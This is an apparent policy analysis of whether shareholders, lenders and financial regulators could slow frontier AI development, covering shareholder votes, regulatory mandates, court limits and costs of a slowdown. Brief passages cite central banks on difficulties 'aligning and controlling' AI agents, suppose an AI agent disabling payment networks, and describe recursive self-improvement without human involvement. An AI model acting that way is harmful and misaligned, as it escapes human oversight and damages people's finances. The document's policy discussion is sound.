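Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Most fail, and those that pass usually don't bind the company (Insurance Journal, 2026). Investors have used them to ask large technology companies about several risks from AI.

| Company and year | What the resolution requested | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
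| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on how it obtains AI training data | 36% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centers and its emissions targets | 18% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on how it oversees AI training data | 12% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 4% |

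None of these resolutions would have required a safety test before training or limited the size of a model. Average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

The founders' control of most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta doesn't fully explain the defeats. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that without the shares that carry ten votes each, the resolution on training data would have won 38 percent of the vote and the one on the audit committee only 11 or 12 percent. Glass Lewis interprets such results as a sign that investors worry about AI but prefer to let boards decide how to oversee it.

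A losing vote can still have some effect. After the 2023 vote, Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI, according to Open MIC, the advocacy group behind the resolution. Microsoft did not describe the report as a response to the vote and may have planned it anyway. Shareholders will vote again on December 8, 2026, on whether the company should examine how customers, including armed forces, misuse its technology. The investors who filed that resolution hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Their stake is about a ten-thousandth of the company.

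Shareholder votes of this kind may become rarer. The SEC stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave resolutions off the ballot for the 2026 season, and none of the seven resolutions that Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote. The SEC also wants to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, although Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

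### Threatening to sell

Investors could instead threaten to sell their shares, but Norway's wealth fund, the largest fund with published expectations on AI, has given up that threat for now. Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions in November 2025, partly out of concern that the rules might force it to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Under the temporary guidelines, the fund can raise ethical concerns with companies but makes no decisions to exclude them, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*. An expert committee proposed new rules in October 2026. Schjerva (2026) warns in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies could in practice be largely protected from divestment.

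The most relevant campaign is about war rather than the loss of control over AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* links 182 pension funds to 32 companies whose AI has current or possible military uses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Pension funds often invest in AI developers through venture capital funds, so they have no direct say over the developers. The Centre wants pension funds to write conditions into their contracts with the fund managers and to refuse investments that breach certain limits. Pension funds could use the same contracts to ask for safety tests, but the fund managers would still have to persuade the developers.

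Early investors have a lot to lose by selling. The University of Michigan's investment in OpenAI has a target payout of $2 billion, according to The EDU Ledger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI and Some Are Already Cashing In*, and the university's whole endowment was worth $17.9 billion in 2025. *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* argues that selling for ethical reasons also exposes universities to lawsuits.

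### Would the funders want caution?

When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pushed for his return. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The investors had no legal right to overrule the board, but Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

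When the board fired Altman, it said only that he was not consistently candid with it, though the episode is often described as a defeat for safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. Whatever the board's reasons, investors helped to reverse a decision by directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not profit.

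Investors have also shown that conditions on funding can work. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October. SoftBank used its influence to get a more conventional company that investors could profit from. If a single investor could get a frontier developer to change its legal structure, a large enough investor could probably get it to accept outside testing.

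Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious, because they receive the same interest however successful the developer becomes. Suppose a developer owes $3 billion. If it releases a model now, there is a 95 percent chance it will be worth $20 billion and a 5 percent chance that an accident or a legal ban will leave it worthless. If it spends six months on tests, it avoids that risk but will be worth only $18 billion. Shareholders expect $16.15 billion from an immediate release and $15 billion from waiting, so they prefer the release. Lenders expect $2.85 billion from the release and the full $3 billion from waiting, so they prefer the tests.

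That changes if the developer is short of cash. If it had a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt during the six months, lenders would expect only $2.7 billion from waiting and would want the model released. Lenders are therefore least likely to support testing during a credit squeeze, when developers most need their money. A guarantee further weakens lenders' interest in safety, because the guarantor would repay them after an accident.

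In September 2026, OpenAI said it would not list its shares that year while it continued its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The decision delayed one source of funding and spared the company some pressure from public shareholders.

A law could give lenders a stronger reason to care about model safety. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* that both companies have called for structured limits on the most advanced models. If governments could halt a training run that broke such limits, a breach could cut off the revenue needed to repay a loan. Banks might then write the limits into their contracts, as Citigroup and JPMorgan did with the chip rules, even if they cared only about being repaid.

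## Would financial regulators be exceeding their mandates?

Financial regulators are allowed to restrict lending for AI that endangers banks, even if the restriction also slows AI. Using the same powers mainly to stop dangerous training runs would probably exceed their mandates in the United States, Britain and the euro area, unless a legislature had first given them that task.

### The case for staying out of AI policy

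Legislatures give financial regulators unusual freedom. Central bankers can tighten credit without asking parliament, and they serve fixed terms so that politicians can't easily punish them for unpopular decisions. The usual defense is that the job is narrow. Central banks keep prices stable and banks solvent, and securities regulators protect investors. Deciding that a lawful industry should grow more slowly is a much broader choice, with consequences for jobs, medicine and military power, and voters can't remove a central banker who gets it wrong.

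A regulator that slowed AI on its own initiative would impose a limit that the legislature had not passed. AI companies and their political allies would probably respond by attacking its independence, which it needs for unpopular work such as raising interest rates. Later governments could also copy the method. If one regulator could cut off credit to AI developers because it considered their work dangerous, another could do the same to oil companies or abortion clinics.

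Central banks already have trouble defending their independence. In *Central bank independence*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) argued that the concept is incomplete and therefore more open to challenge. He said that independence for financial stability work is "not robust enough", according to headlines collected by Metals Mine (2026). One likely reason is that anyone can check whether inflation is on target, but there is no agreed measure of financial stability. In September, Bailey warned that populists may brand independent institutions an "unrepresentative elite", according to Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns populism a ‘serious challenge’ to Bank of England’s independence*. That accusation would be more convincing if a central bank held back AI without a law authorising it to do so.

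### Operation Choke Point and the reaction

In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. It hoped to cut fraudsters off from the payment system, and sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. In the first settlement, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million after letting a payment processor take money from consumers' accounts despite signs of fraud.

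Some lawful businesses also lost their bank accounts. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with higher risk. The list included both fraudulent schemes and legal businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. A bank that knew about the list and the subpoenas had reason to drop all of these customers, even if nobody had ordered it to.

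Republicans in Congress investigated, and the FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. The Justice Department ended the operation and in 2017 called it misguided. Payday lenders sued the FDIC, which settled in 2019 without paying them anything. Internal reviews were less critical. The Justice Department's ethics office found no evidence that its lawyers had forced banks to drop lawful customers, and the FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency had played only a minor part in the operation.

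Choke Point did little lasting harm to its targets' funding, but the political reaction continued for more than a decade. It grew after the FDIC asked roughly two dozen banks in 2022 and 2023 to pause their plans for cryptocurrency services, which critics called "Choke Point 2.0". Earlier, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued a rule on fair access to banking. The Biden administration put it on hold, and Trump returned to the subject in 2025 with an order covering more institutions, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

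That order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), describes Choke Point as a systematic effort to push banks away from lawful industries. It tells regulators to look for banks that have refused customers, or given them worse terms, because of lawful business activities that the banks disfavor "for political reasons". Regulators can fine any of these banks that have broken an existing law.

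The order accepts decisions based on an individual customer's risks, so a bank that asked an AI developer for safety tests because it feared a default would have a good defense. It would have a weaker defense if it refused every frontier developer because its directors opposed superintelligence. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, and a later president could revoke it.

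### What American bank regulators can still do

Two new rules limit American regulators' informal pressure on banks. The first, which the OCC and the FDIC (2026) adopted in April, removes reputation risk from bank supervision. Reputation risk is the danger that an unpopular customer or activity will damage a bank's standing. The agencies argued that nobody could measure it reliably, that it had not helped them predict bank failures, and that it let officials favor some industries over others. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine.

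The April rule also forbids the two agencies from acting against banks to discourage lawful business that officials disfavor for political reasons. A regulator could argue that fear of an AI catastrophe isn't political, but AI companies would dispute that, and the regulator would have to persuade a court.

The second rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main legal ground on which supervisors can order a bank to change its behavior. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be imprudent and either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that harm must be likely, not merely possible. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform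 standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

Suppose a bank with $100 billion of capital lends $2 billion to a data center that has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. A default that lost the bank 60 percent of the loan would cost it $1.2 billion, or 1.2 percent of its capital. Supervisors would struggle to show that this one loan was likely to do material harm. They could issue a formal warning on weaker evidence, if they could reasonably expect such harm. They could not issue one on the grounds that the tenant was training a dangerous model.

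Some critics objected that the rule ignores dangers to the financial system as a whole. The OCC and FDIC replied that Congress expanded this power in 1966 to protect individual banks and the deposit insurance fund, so those wider dangers are not its focus. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

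Bank regulators could still raise risk weights on AI loans if they had evidence of likely losses, because a 1983 law explicitly allows them to set minimum capital levels. They would have to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the final rule in court. Guidance is faster to issue but has less legal force. In 2017, Congress's Government Accountability Office found that the 2013 guidance on leveraged loans was legally a rule that the agencies should have submitted to Congress. The OCC and FDIC withdrew that guidance in December 2025.

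### Wider American powers and their limits

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has the broadest mandate of any American financial regulator. Congress told it to identify threats to financial stability, including those that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace" (Federal Register, 2026). A cyberattack by an AI agent could be such a threat. The council can collect data, warn other regulators and recommend new rules, so its mandate clearly lets it study dangerous AI.

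The council's main binding power is much narrower. With a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary's, it can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. A company qualifies only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. A large private credit firm might meet that test, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

In March 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose making this power harder to use, according to the U.S. Treasury. Under the proposal, a company's troubles would have to threaten severe damage to the American economy. The council would also estimate how likely those troubles were and judge whether the benefits of supervision justified the costs. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) connects the cost-benefit test to a 2016 ruling that canceled the insurer MetLife's designation. The council would also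 begin treating obstacles to economic growth as possible threats to stability, so a future council could object to a rule that slowed AI investment.

The SEC's mandate is to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital. It could require companies to disclose more about AI risks that matter to investors, but a rule meant to make fundraising harder would conflict with the last of these goals. Even a disclosure rule might not survive. The SEC adopted one on climate in March 2024, suspended it a month later when states and companies sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025.

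American courts also apply the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general authority over power-plant emissions to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.

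A judge would see the use of a general power over bank safety to move capital away from AI in much the same way. The economic significance would be easy to prove because so much money is at stake. An ordinary increase in capital requirements for risky loans would be legally safer, because Congress told bank regulators to set those requirements.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

A regulator might try to avoid these limits by quietly asking banks to stay away from AI developers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of using this tactic against gun groups after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, Vullo told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some legal violations if it stopped doing business with such groups.

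In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had alleged a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the Court had to assume the allegations were true at that stage. The NRA still lost its claim for damages in 2025, when an appeals court dismissed the case after finding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

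The decision in *NRA v. Vullo* allows officials to criticize an organization and try to persuade others. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her opinion, quoted by the ABA Journal, that Vullo could also pursue real violations of insurance law. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) places the line between convincing and coercing. A central banker could therefore give a speech urging banks to consider AI dangers, but couldn't threaten to penalize a bank for lending to a developer that had campaigned against AI laws.

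*Vullo* is less useful to a developer that only wants a loan, because the case is about punishing speech and building a data center is not speech. To rely on it, the developer would have to show that the regulator was reacting to its opinions, or persuade a court that training a model is a form of expression.

### British and European mandates

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee's first objective is financial stability, and its second is to support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. Even to protect stability, the law doesn't let it take action that it believes would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to long-term growth. An AI company would cite that limit if the committee tried to restrict its funding.

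The committee can recommend almost anything within its mandate, but it can give binding orders only on matters that the Treasury has listed with Parliament's approval. One of these is how much extra capital banks must hold against their lending to commercial property and to other financial firms. That might cover a mortgage on a data center or a loan to a private credit fund. It would not obviously cover a loan to an AI developer to buy chips, so the committee might need the Treasury and Parliament to extend the list.

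The euro area's rules are harder to change because they are in a treaty, and every European Union member must ratify any amendment. The European Central Bank's primary objective is price stability. If price stability isn't endangered, the bank must also support the Union's general economic policies to help achieve the Union's wider aims. Those aims include protecting the environment, but they are a poor basis for slowing AI because they also include promoting "scientific and technological advance".

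Current European policy also favors more investment in technology. The ECB's vice president, Boris Vujcic, called for more market-based finance to help Europe develop new companies, along with rules to protect financial stability from AI and government debt (Dow Jones, *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt*, 2026).

The ECB has a separate legal basis for supervising banks. A 2013 regulation requires it to protect their safety and the stability of the financial system, and lets it set higher capital buffers than national authorities do. It could use this power against risky AI debt, but it would have to show that doing so was proportionate. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without adequately explaining why the benefits outweighed the side effects. The EU's top court had already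 approved the purchases, and they continued after the ECB provided more documents.

### How central banks divided over climate

Central banks faced a similar choice over climate change and responded differently. In January 2023, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said the Fed was not, and would not become, a "climate policymaker". He thought it would be wrong to use interest rates or bank supervision to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation. The Fed still accepted a narrow duty to make sure banks managed their climate risks, and it tested six large banks against climate scenarios that year. In January 2025, it left an international network of central banks working on climate.

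The ECB went further in October 2022, when it began favoring companies with better climate records in its corporate bond purchases. It said this would reduce its own financial risks and support the EU's climate policy. As a bank supervisor, it also fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €188,000 in 2025 for failing to assess its climate risks on time. That July, it announced plans to assign a lower value to some companies' bonds as collateral when climate policy might make them less valuable.

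Some European central bankers thought this went too far. Jens Weidmann, who led Germany's central bank until 2021, argued that elected governments should decide which industries to favor. But the ECB could point to its secondary objective and to a binding European climate law. For AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to stop scaling. The ECB could cite the Act when asking banks about safety checks, but would find it much harder to use it to justify less lending for AI.

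### What central banks have said about dangerous AI

Central banks have begun to discuss AI itself as a danger, as well as the debt that finances it. The Bank of England's November 2026 stability report used language close to that of AI safety researchers, referring to recent incidents that showed "challenges in aligning and controlling" AI agents, both individually and in groups. It said these developments were making cyber and operational risks a greater threat to financial stability.

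European officials have been even more outspoken. In June, ECB president Christine Lagarde warned that AI could trigger financial crises and called for international governance modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties (Stan, 2026, *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*). In November, another ECB official, Cornelia Holthausen, warned about the technology's speed (Central Banking, 2026, *AI may be going too far, too fast*).

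Other warnings are about investors. In November 2025, Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson warned that a sudden loss of optimism about AI could tighten financial conditions, according to Orrick's *Fed vice chair highlights AI’s economic potential and financial stability risks* (2025). A year later, Bailey said AI investment could threaten stability if returns disappointed or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*.

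So far, central banks have responded mainly by asking banks to protect themselves. The ECB gave large euro-area banks until October 31, 2026, to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Global Relay's *ECB urges eurozone banks to step up action on AI-enabled cyber threats*. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called for stronger resilience and international cooperation. When Lagarde drew her comparison with nuclear treaties, she was appealing to governments, which negotiate treaties, and didn't claim a new power for the ECB.

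### Can a stability mandate cover dangerous models?

The best reply to the objection is that a disaster doesn't have to begin in a bank to threaten the financial system. If an AI agent disabled payment networks or destroyed banks' records, depositors could lose access to their money and markets might close. A regulator responsible for stability would be neglecting its job if it ignored this danger because it came from a technology company. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that central bankers at a conference in Portugal were already linking AI to their stability mandate.

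But a mandate to reduce a danger doesn't give a regulator every means of doing so. A central bank worried about war can make banks prepare for it, but can't set defense policy. Restricting credit would also be an indirect way to prevent an AI cyberattack, since the attacker might use a model whose developer never borrowed from a bank.

The result of a cost-benefit test would depend heavily on guesses. Suppose an AI attack that would cost the financial system $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, which makes the expected annual loss $5 billion. Suppose also that a higher risk weight reduces AI lending by 4 percent, as in the earlier example, and reduces the chance of an attack by the same proportion. The rule would prevent $200 million of expected losses a year. If banks held $100 billion of AI loans and charged an extra 0.52 percentage points, borrowers would pay $520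 million more a year, so the rule would look too expensive. If the attack would cost $2 trillion, the benefit would rise to $800 million and the rule would look worthwhile, but nobody has the data to choose between the two estimates of the attack's cost.

### Financial reasons, pretexts and new laws

Whether a rule is legitimate depends on why the regulator adopted it and who authorized that purpose. The table compares a rule based on real financial risk, a rule that uses financial risk as a pretext, and a rule passed by a legislature to slow AI.

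| | Real financial risk | Pretext | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Limit on loans that depend on Google's guarantees | Very high risk weight for the largest training sites, however safe the loans | Ban on bank loans for training runs without a safety certificate |
| Who decides to slow AI? | Nobody | The regulator | The legislature |
| When should the rule end? | When banks' exposure falls | When the regulator thinks AI is safe | When the law's conditions are met |
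| Likely result in court | Regulator wins | Regulator loses if challengers can prove its purpose | Regulator wins if it follows the law |

A rule based on financial risk remains legitimate even if some officials who adopted it are glad it slows AI. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons besides the one it gives. But it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason, that it needed the data to enforce voting rights, appeared contrived. British courts can overturn a decision that uses a power for a purpose Parliament did not intend, and European courts can do so for "misuse of powers".

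Regulators would struggle to use financial risk as a pretext for slowing frontier AI, because loans to the largest training sites can be among the safest in AI finance. A regulator that gave those loans the highest risk weights, while leaving loans to financially weak neoclouds alone, would have to explain why. Judges could also compare the rule with how regulators treat equally risky loans to shipping or real estate.

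A legislature could give financial regulators the authority by adding a new purpose to their mandates. Lawmakers have often used financial rules for aims other than financial stability. Banks must look for money laundering, for example, because legislatures wanted to catch criminals. The Dodd-Frank Act made listed companies report whether their products contained certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups were profiting from the trade. Courts can still limit such laws, and an appeals court struck down part of the minerals requirement because it forced companies to make statements about their own products.

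New purposes can also favor the industry. In 2023, Parliament told Britain's main financial regulators to support economic growth and international competitiveness as a secondary objective. For the same reason, a government could ask them to help AI companies raise money.

A law meant to slow AI would protect regulators' independence best if it left them little to decide. Lawmakers could define the training runs they wanted to restrict and have a specialist AI agency certify that a developer had met the safety conditions. Bank supervisors would only check that banks had seen a valid certificate before lending, much as they already check that banks screen customers against sanctions lists.

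## What would a finance-based slowdown cost, and would direct AI rules work better?

A financial rule strict enough to slow AI scaling would also hurt builders, savers and borrowers who have nothing to do with dangerous models. Rules for frontier training would be better targeted and would cover companies that don't need to borrow, such as Google. Finance would probably be most useful as a way to enforce those rules.

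### AI's share of growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate.

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI could be driving about a third of growth. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent growth across three quarters to AI investment.

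Counting investment alone overstates what the United States would lose, because many of the chips come from abroad. If a company imports $1 billion of chips, the national accounts add $1 billion of investment and subtract $1 billion of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that these two effects were about equal in the third quarter. Much of the immediate loss from fewer chip orders would therefore fall on the countries that make the chips, although American construction workers would be more exposed to a slowdown.

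AI also supports growth through share prices. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate although total wages had risen only 0.6 percent after inflation over the past year. Baker thinks richer households were spending some of their stock market gains.

Some people would benefit if AI companies built less. Baker reports that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter. Investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Home builders might also get cheaper loans, although Baker doubts the common view that AI caused most of the recent rise in interest rates.

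### Savers, and the problem of timing

Seven large technology companies made up 35 percent of the American stock market in late 2025, according to Ramzanali. A pension fund that kept 60 percent of its assets in the whole market would have had 21 percent in those seven. If their shares fell by a third, the fund would lose 7 percent of its assets.

Insurers and pension funds that hold AI debt could lose money too. If a rule raised interest rates on new AI debt by half a percentage point, the market price of an existing ten-year bond would fall by about 4 percent. An insurer that kept the bond until it matured would still get its money back, unless the borrower could not refinance and defaulted.

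A rule that took effect during a market fall could make the fall worse. Suppose a bank has $13 billion of capital, a 13 percent capital requirement and no capital to spare. It lends $20 billion to AI projects and $80 billion to other borrowers, such as shops and manufacturers, all at a risk weight of 100 percent. If it then loses $1 billion of capital and can't reduce its AI loans, it has to cut its other lending to about $72 billion. If regulators also raise the risk weight on AI loans to 150 percent, its other lending has to fall to about $62 billion.

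Regulators could act during a boom instead, but they would face the most resistance then, because savers would be making money and few loans would have failed. Regulators could reduce the opposition by announcing the rule a year ahead and exempting existing loans and their refinancing. But that would give builders a reason to borrow before the deadline, so construction might speed up at first.

### McCluskey's estimate

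Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated in May 2026 how a deliberate AI pause would affect share prices. The table shows his main estimates, including the effect on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

| Group | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | 43.6% | 34.1% |
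| Hyperscalers | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| S&P 500 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

In McCluskey's scenario, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of the pace it would otherwise have. The losses are large partly because investors had expected AI to raise economic growth to 30 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey also assumes that shares were not in a bubble before the pause.

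The S&P 500 would fall 18.9 percent if AI mattered less to growth and depended less on new training runs, and 35.9 percent if it mattered more and depended more on them. The length of the pause makes much less difference, perhaps partly because McCluskey expects regulation to halve the pace of AI progress even after the pause ends. The index would fall 27.5 percent with a one-year pause and 29.6 percent with a four-year pause.

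The main objection is that the estimate seems to equate the stock market with the economy. Money that left AI shares would move to other industries, and the lasting cost would come from slower productivity growth. McCluskey's own figures partly support this, since companies outside AI recover almost all their losses within a year.

Falling share prices would still affect the economy if households spent less. The immediate fall would wipe out about $20 trillion of market value. If American households bore $12 trillion of that and cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $360 billion less a year, or roughly 1 percent of American output.

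A bank capital rule would be much milder than this pause, reducing AI lending by only 4 percent in the earlier example. McCluskey's estimate is a better guide to the cost of a strict direct rule and to how hard investors would fight one. McCluskey expects the losses to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause.

### The problem of aim

The same data center might run a hospital's AI service and train a frontier model, and a lending rule would make both more expensive.

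The hospital might even suffer more. Final training runs may use only about 5 percent of OpenAI's computing power, by the estimates discussed earlier. If tight credit left OpenAI with 90 units instead of a planned 100, it could still use 5 units for final training runs and serve fewer customers or charge them more.

Regulators could limit the rule to very large data centers. This would spare a small site that served hospitals, but large sites also serve customers, and a developer might avoid the rule by splitting its training among several smaller sites.

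A loan could instead limit how much of a site's computing power the tenant used for research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on inputs such as computing power easy to measure but fairly easy to game. For example, a landlord might find it hard to tell a model practicing tasks in reinforcement learning from one serving customers.

A list of frontier developers would probably work better. Anthropic proposed criteria for identifying them in June 2026, and The Decoder reports that the company wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year. It also wants to eventually replace computing-power thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. A lending rule that used such a list would spare a hospital with its own small model, though it would still affect one that relied on Claude. But a government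 that could draw up the list could also regulate the developers on it directly.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The November essay proposed a law under which developers would have to assess each frontier model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares these evaluators to the examiners that supervisors send into banks.

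The government could block a model's release, its internal use or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power developers use for AI research.

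The plan would harm outsiders less than a lending rule would if regulators rarely blocked anything. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not directly do so. A hospital could keep using existing models, and builders could keep working. But if regulators blocked the leading developers for a long time, investors might suffer losses like those in McCluskey's estimate.

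Regulators would also have to judge which models were too dangerous. Lifland thinks disputes over those judgments are unavoidable with today's methods, but would still rather have the government make the judgments than the companies. Amodei would keep developers liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

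Anthropic's behavior shows why the plan may need a law. The company has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites the gap between this and the plan as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers a substantial sacrifice in a close race, according to Lotz. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

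### The employees' letter and local limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

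Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the problem behind the letter. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but would lose ground if it slowed down alone. An international system could solve this and might include Chinese developers, whom American lending rules would barely affect. But it would take time to build, and governments would still have to agree on when to use it.

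Local limits on data centers are already spreading. In November 2026, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who wanted tougher data-center rules won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Nationally, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the idea of a moratorium was becoming mainstream among House Democrats.

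Like a lending rule, a local ban on data centers is poorly targeted, because it stops a building regardless of what the tenant plans to do there. But it applies even to Google, which can't build where the county refuses permission. Google can look for another county, so scattered bans may only delay construction.

| | Financial rule | Amodei's plan | Employees' letter | Local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
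| Aim | Poor | Good, if the tests work | Good, if the tools work | Poor |
| Reach | Companies that borrow | Frontier developers under the law | Several countries, if they agree | All builders in one area |
| Speed | A year or more | Fast once the law passes | Slow | Years |
| Cost to others | High if strict | Low unless blocks last long | Depends on the tools | Lost local work, but less strain on power and water |
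| Ease of reversal | Easy to repeal, slow to undo | Easy | Depends on the agreement | Needs a new vote or decision |

How quickly a slowdown can be reversed depends on what the rule stopped. Regulators can lower a risk weight quickly, but any data centers the rule had prevented would still take years to build. If the government had instead blocked a training run, the developer would still have the chips and could start as soon as the block ended. A training block is therefore easier to correct if it was a mistake, but a less cautious government could also undo the slowdown almost immediately.

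### Using finance to enforce a direct rule

The best case for using finance to slow AI starts with existing institutions. Bank supervisors have trained examiners and receive regular reports on loans, while a new AI agency would have to hire people and develop tests. Regulators can also raise a risk weight from 100 to 110 percent and watch what happens before going further. These advantages matter less if private credit replaces the banks' loans or if a court rules that regulators have exceeded their mandates.

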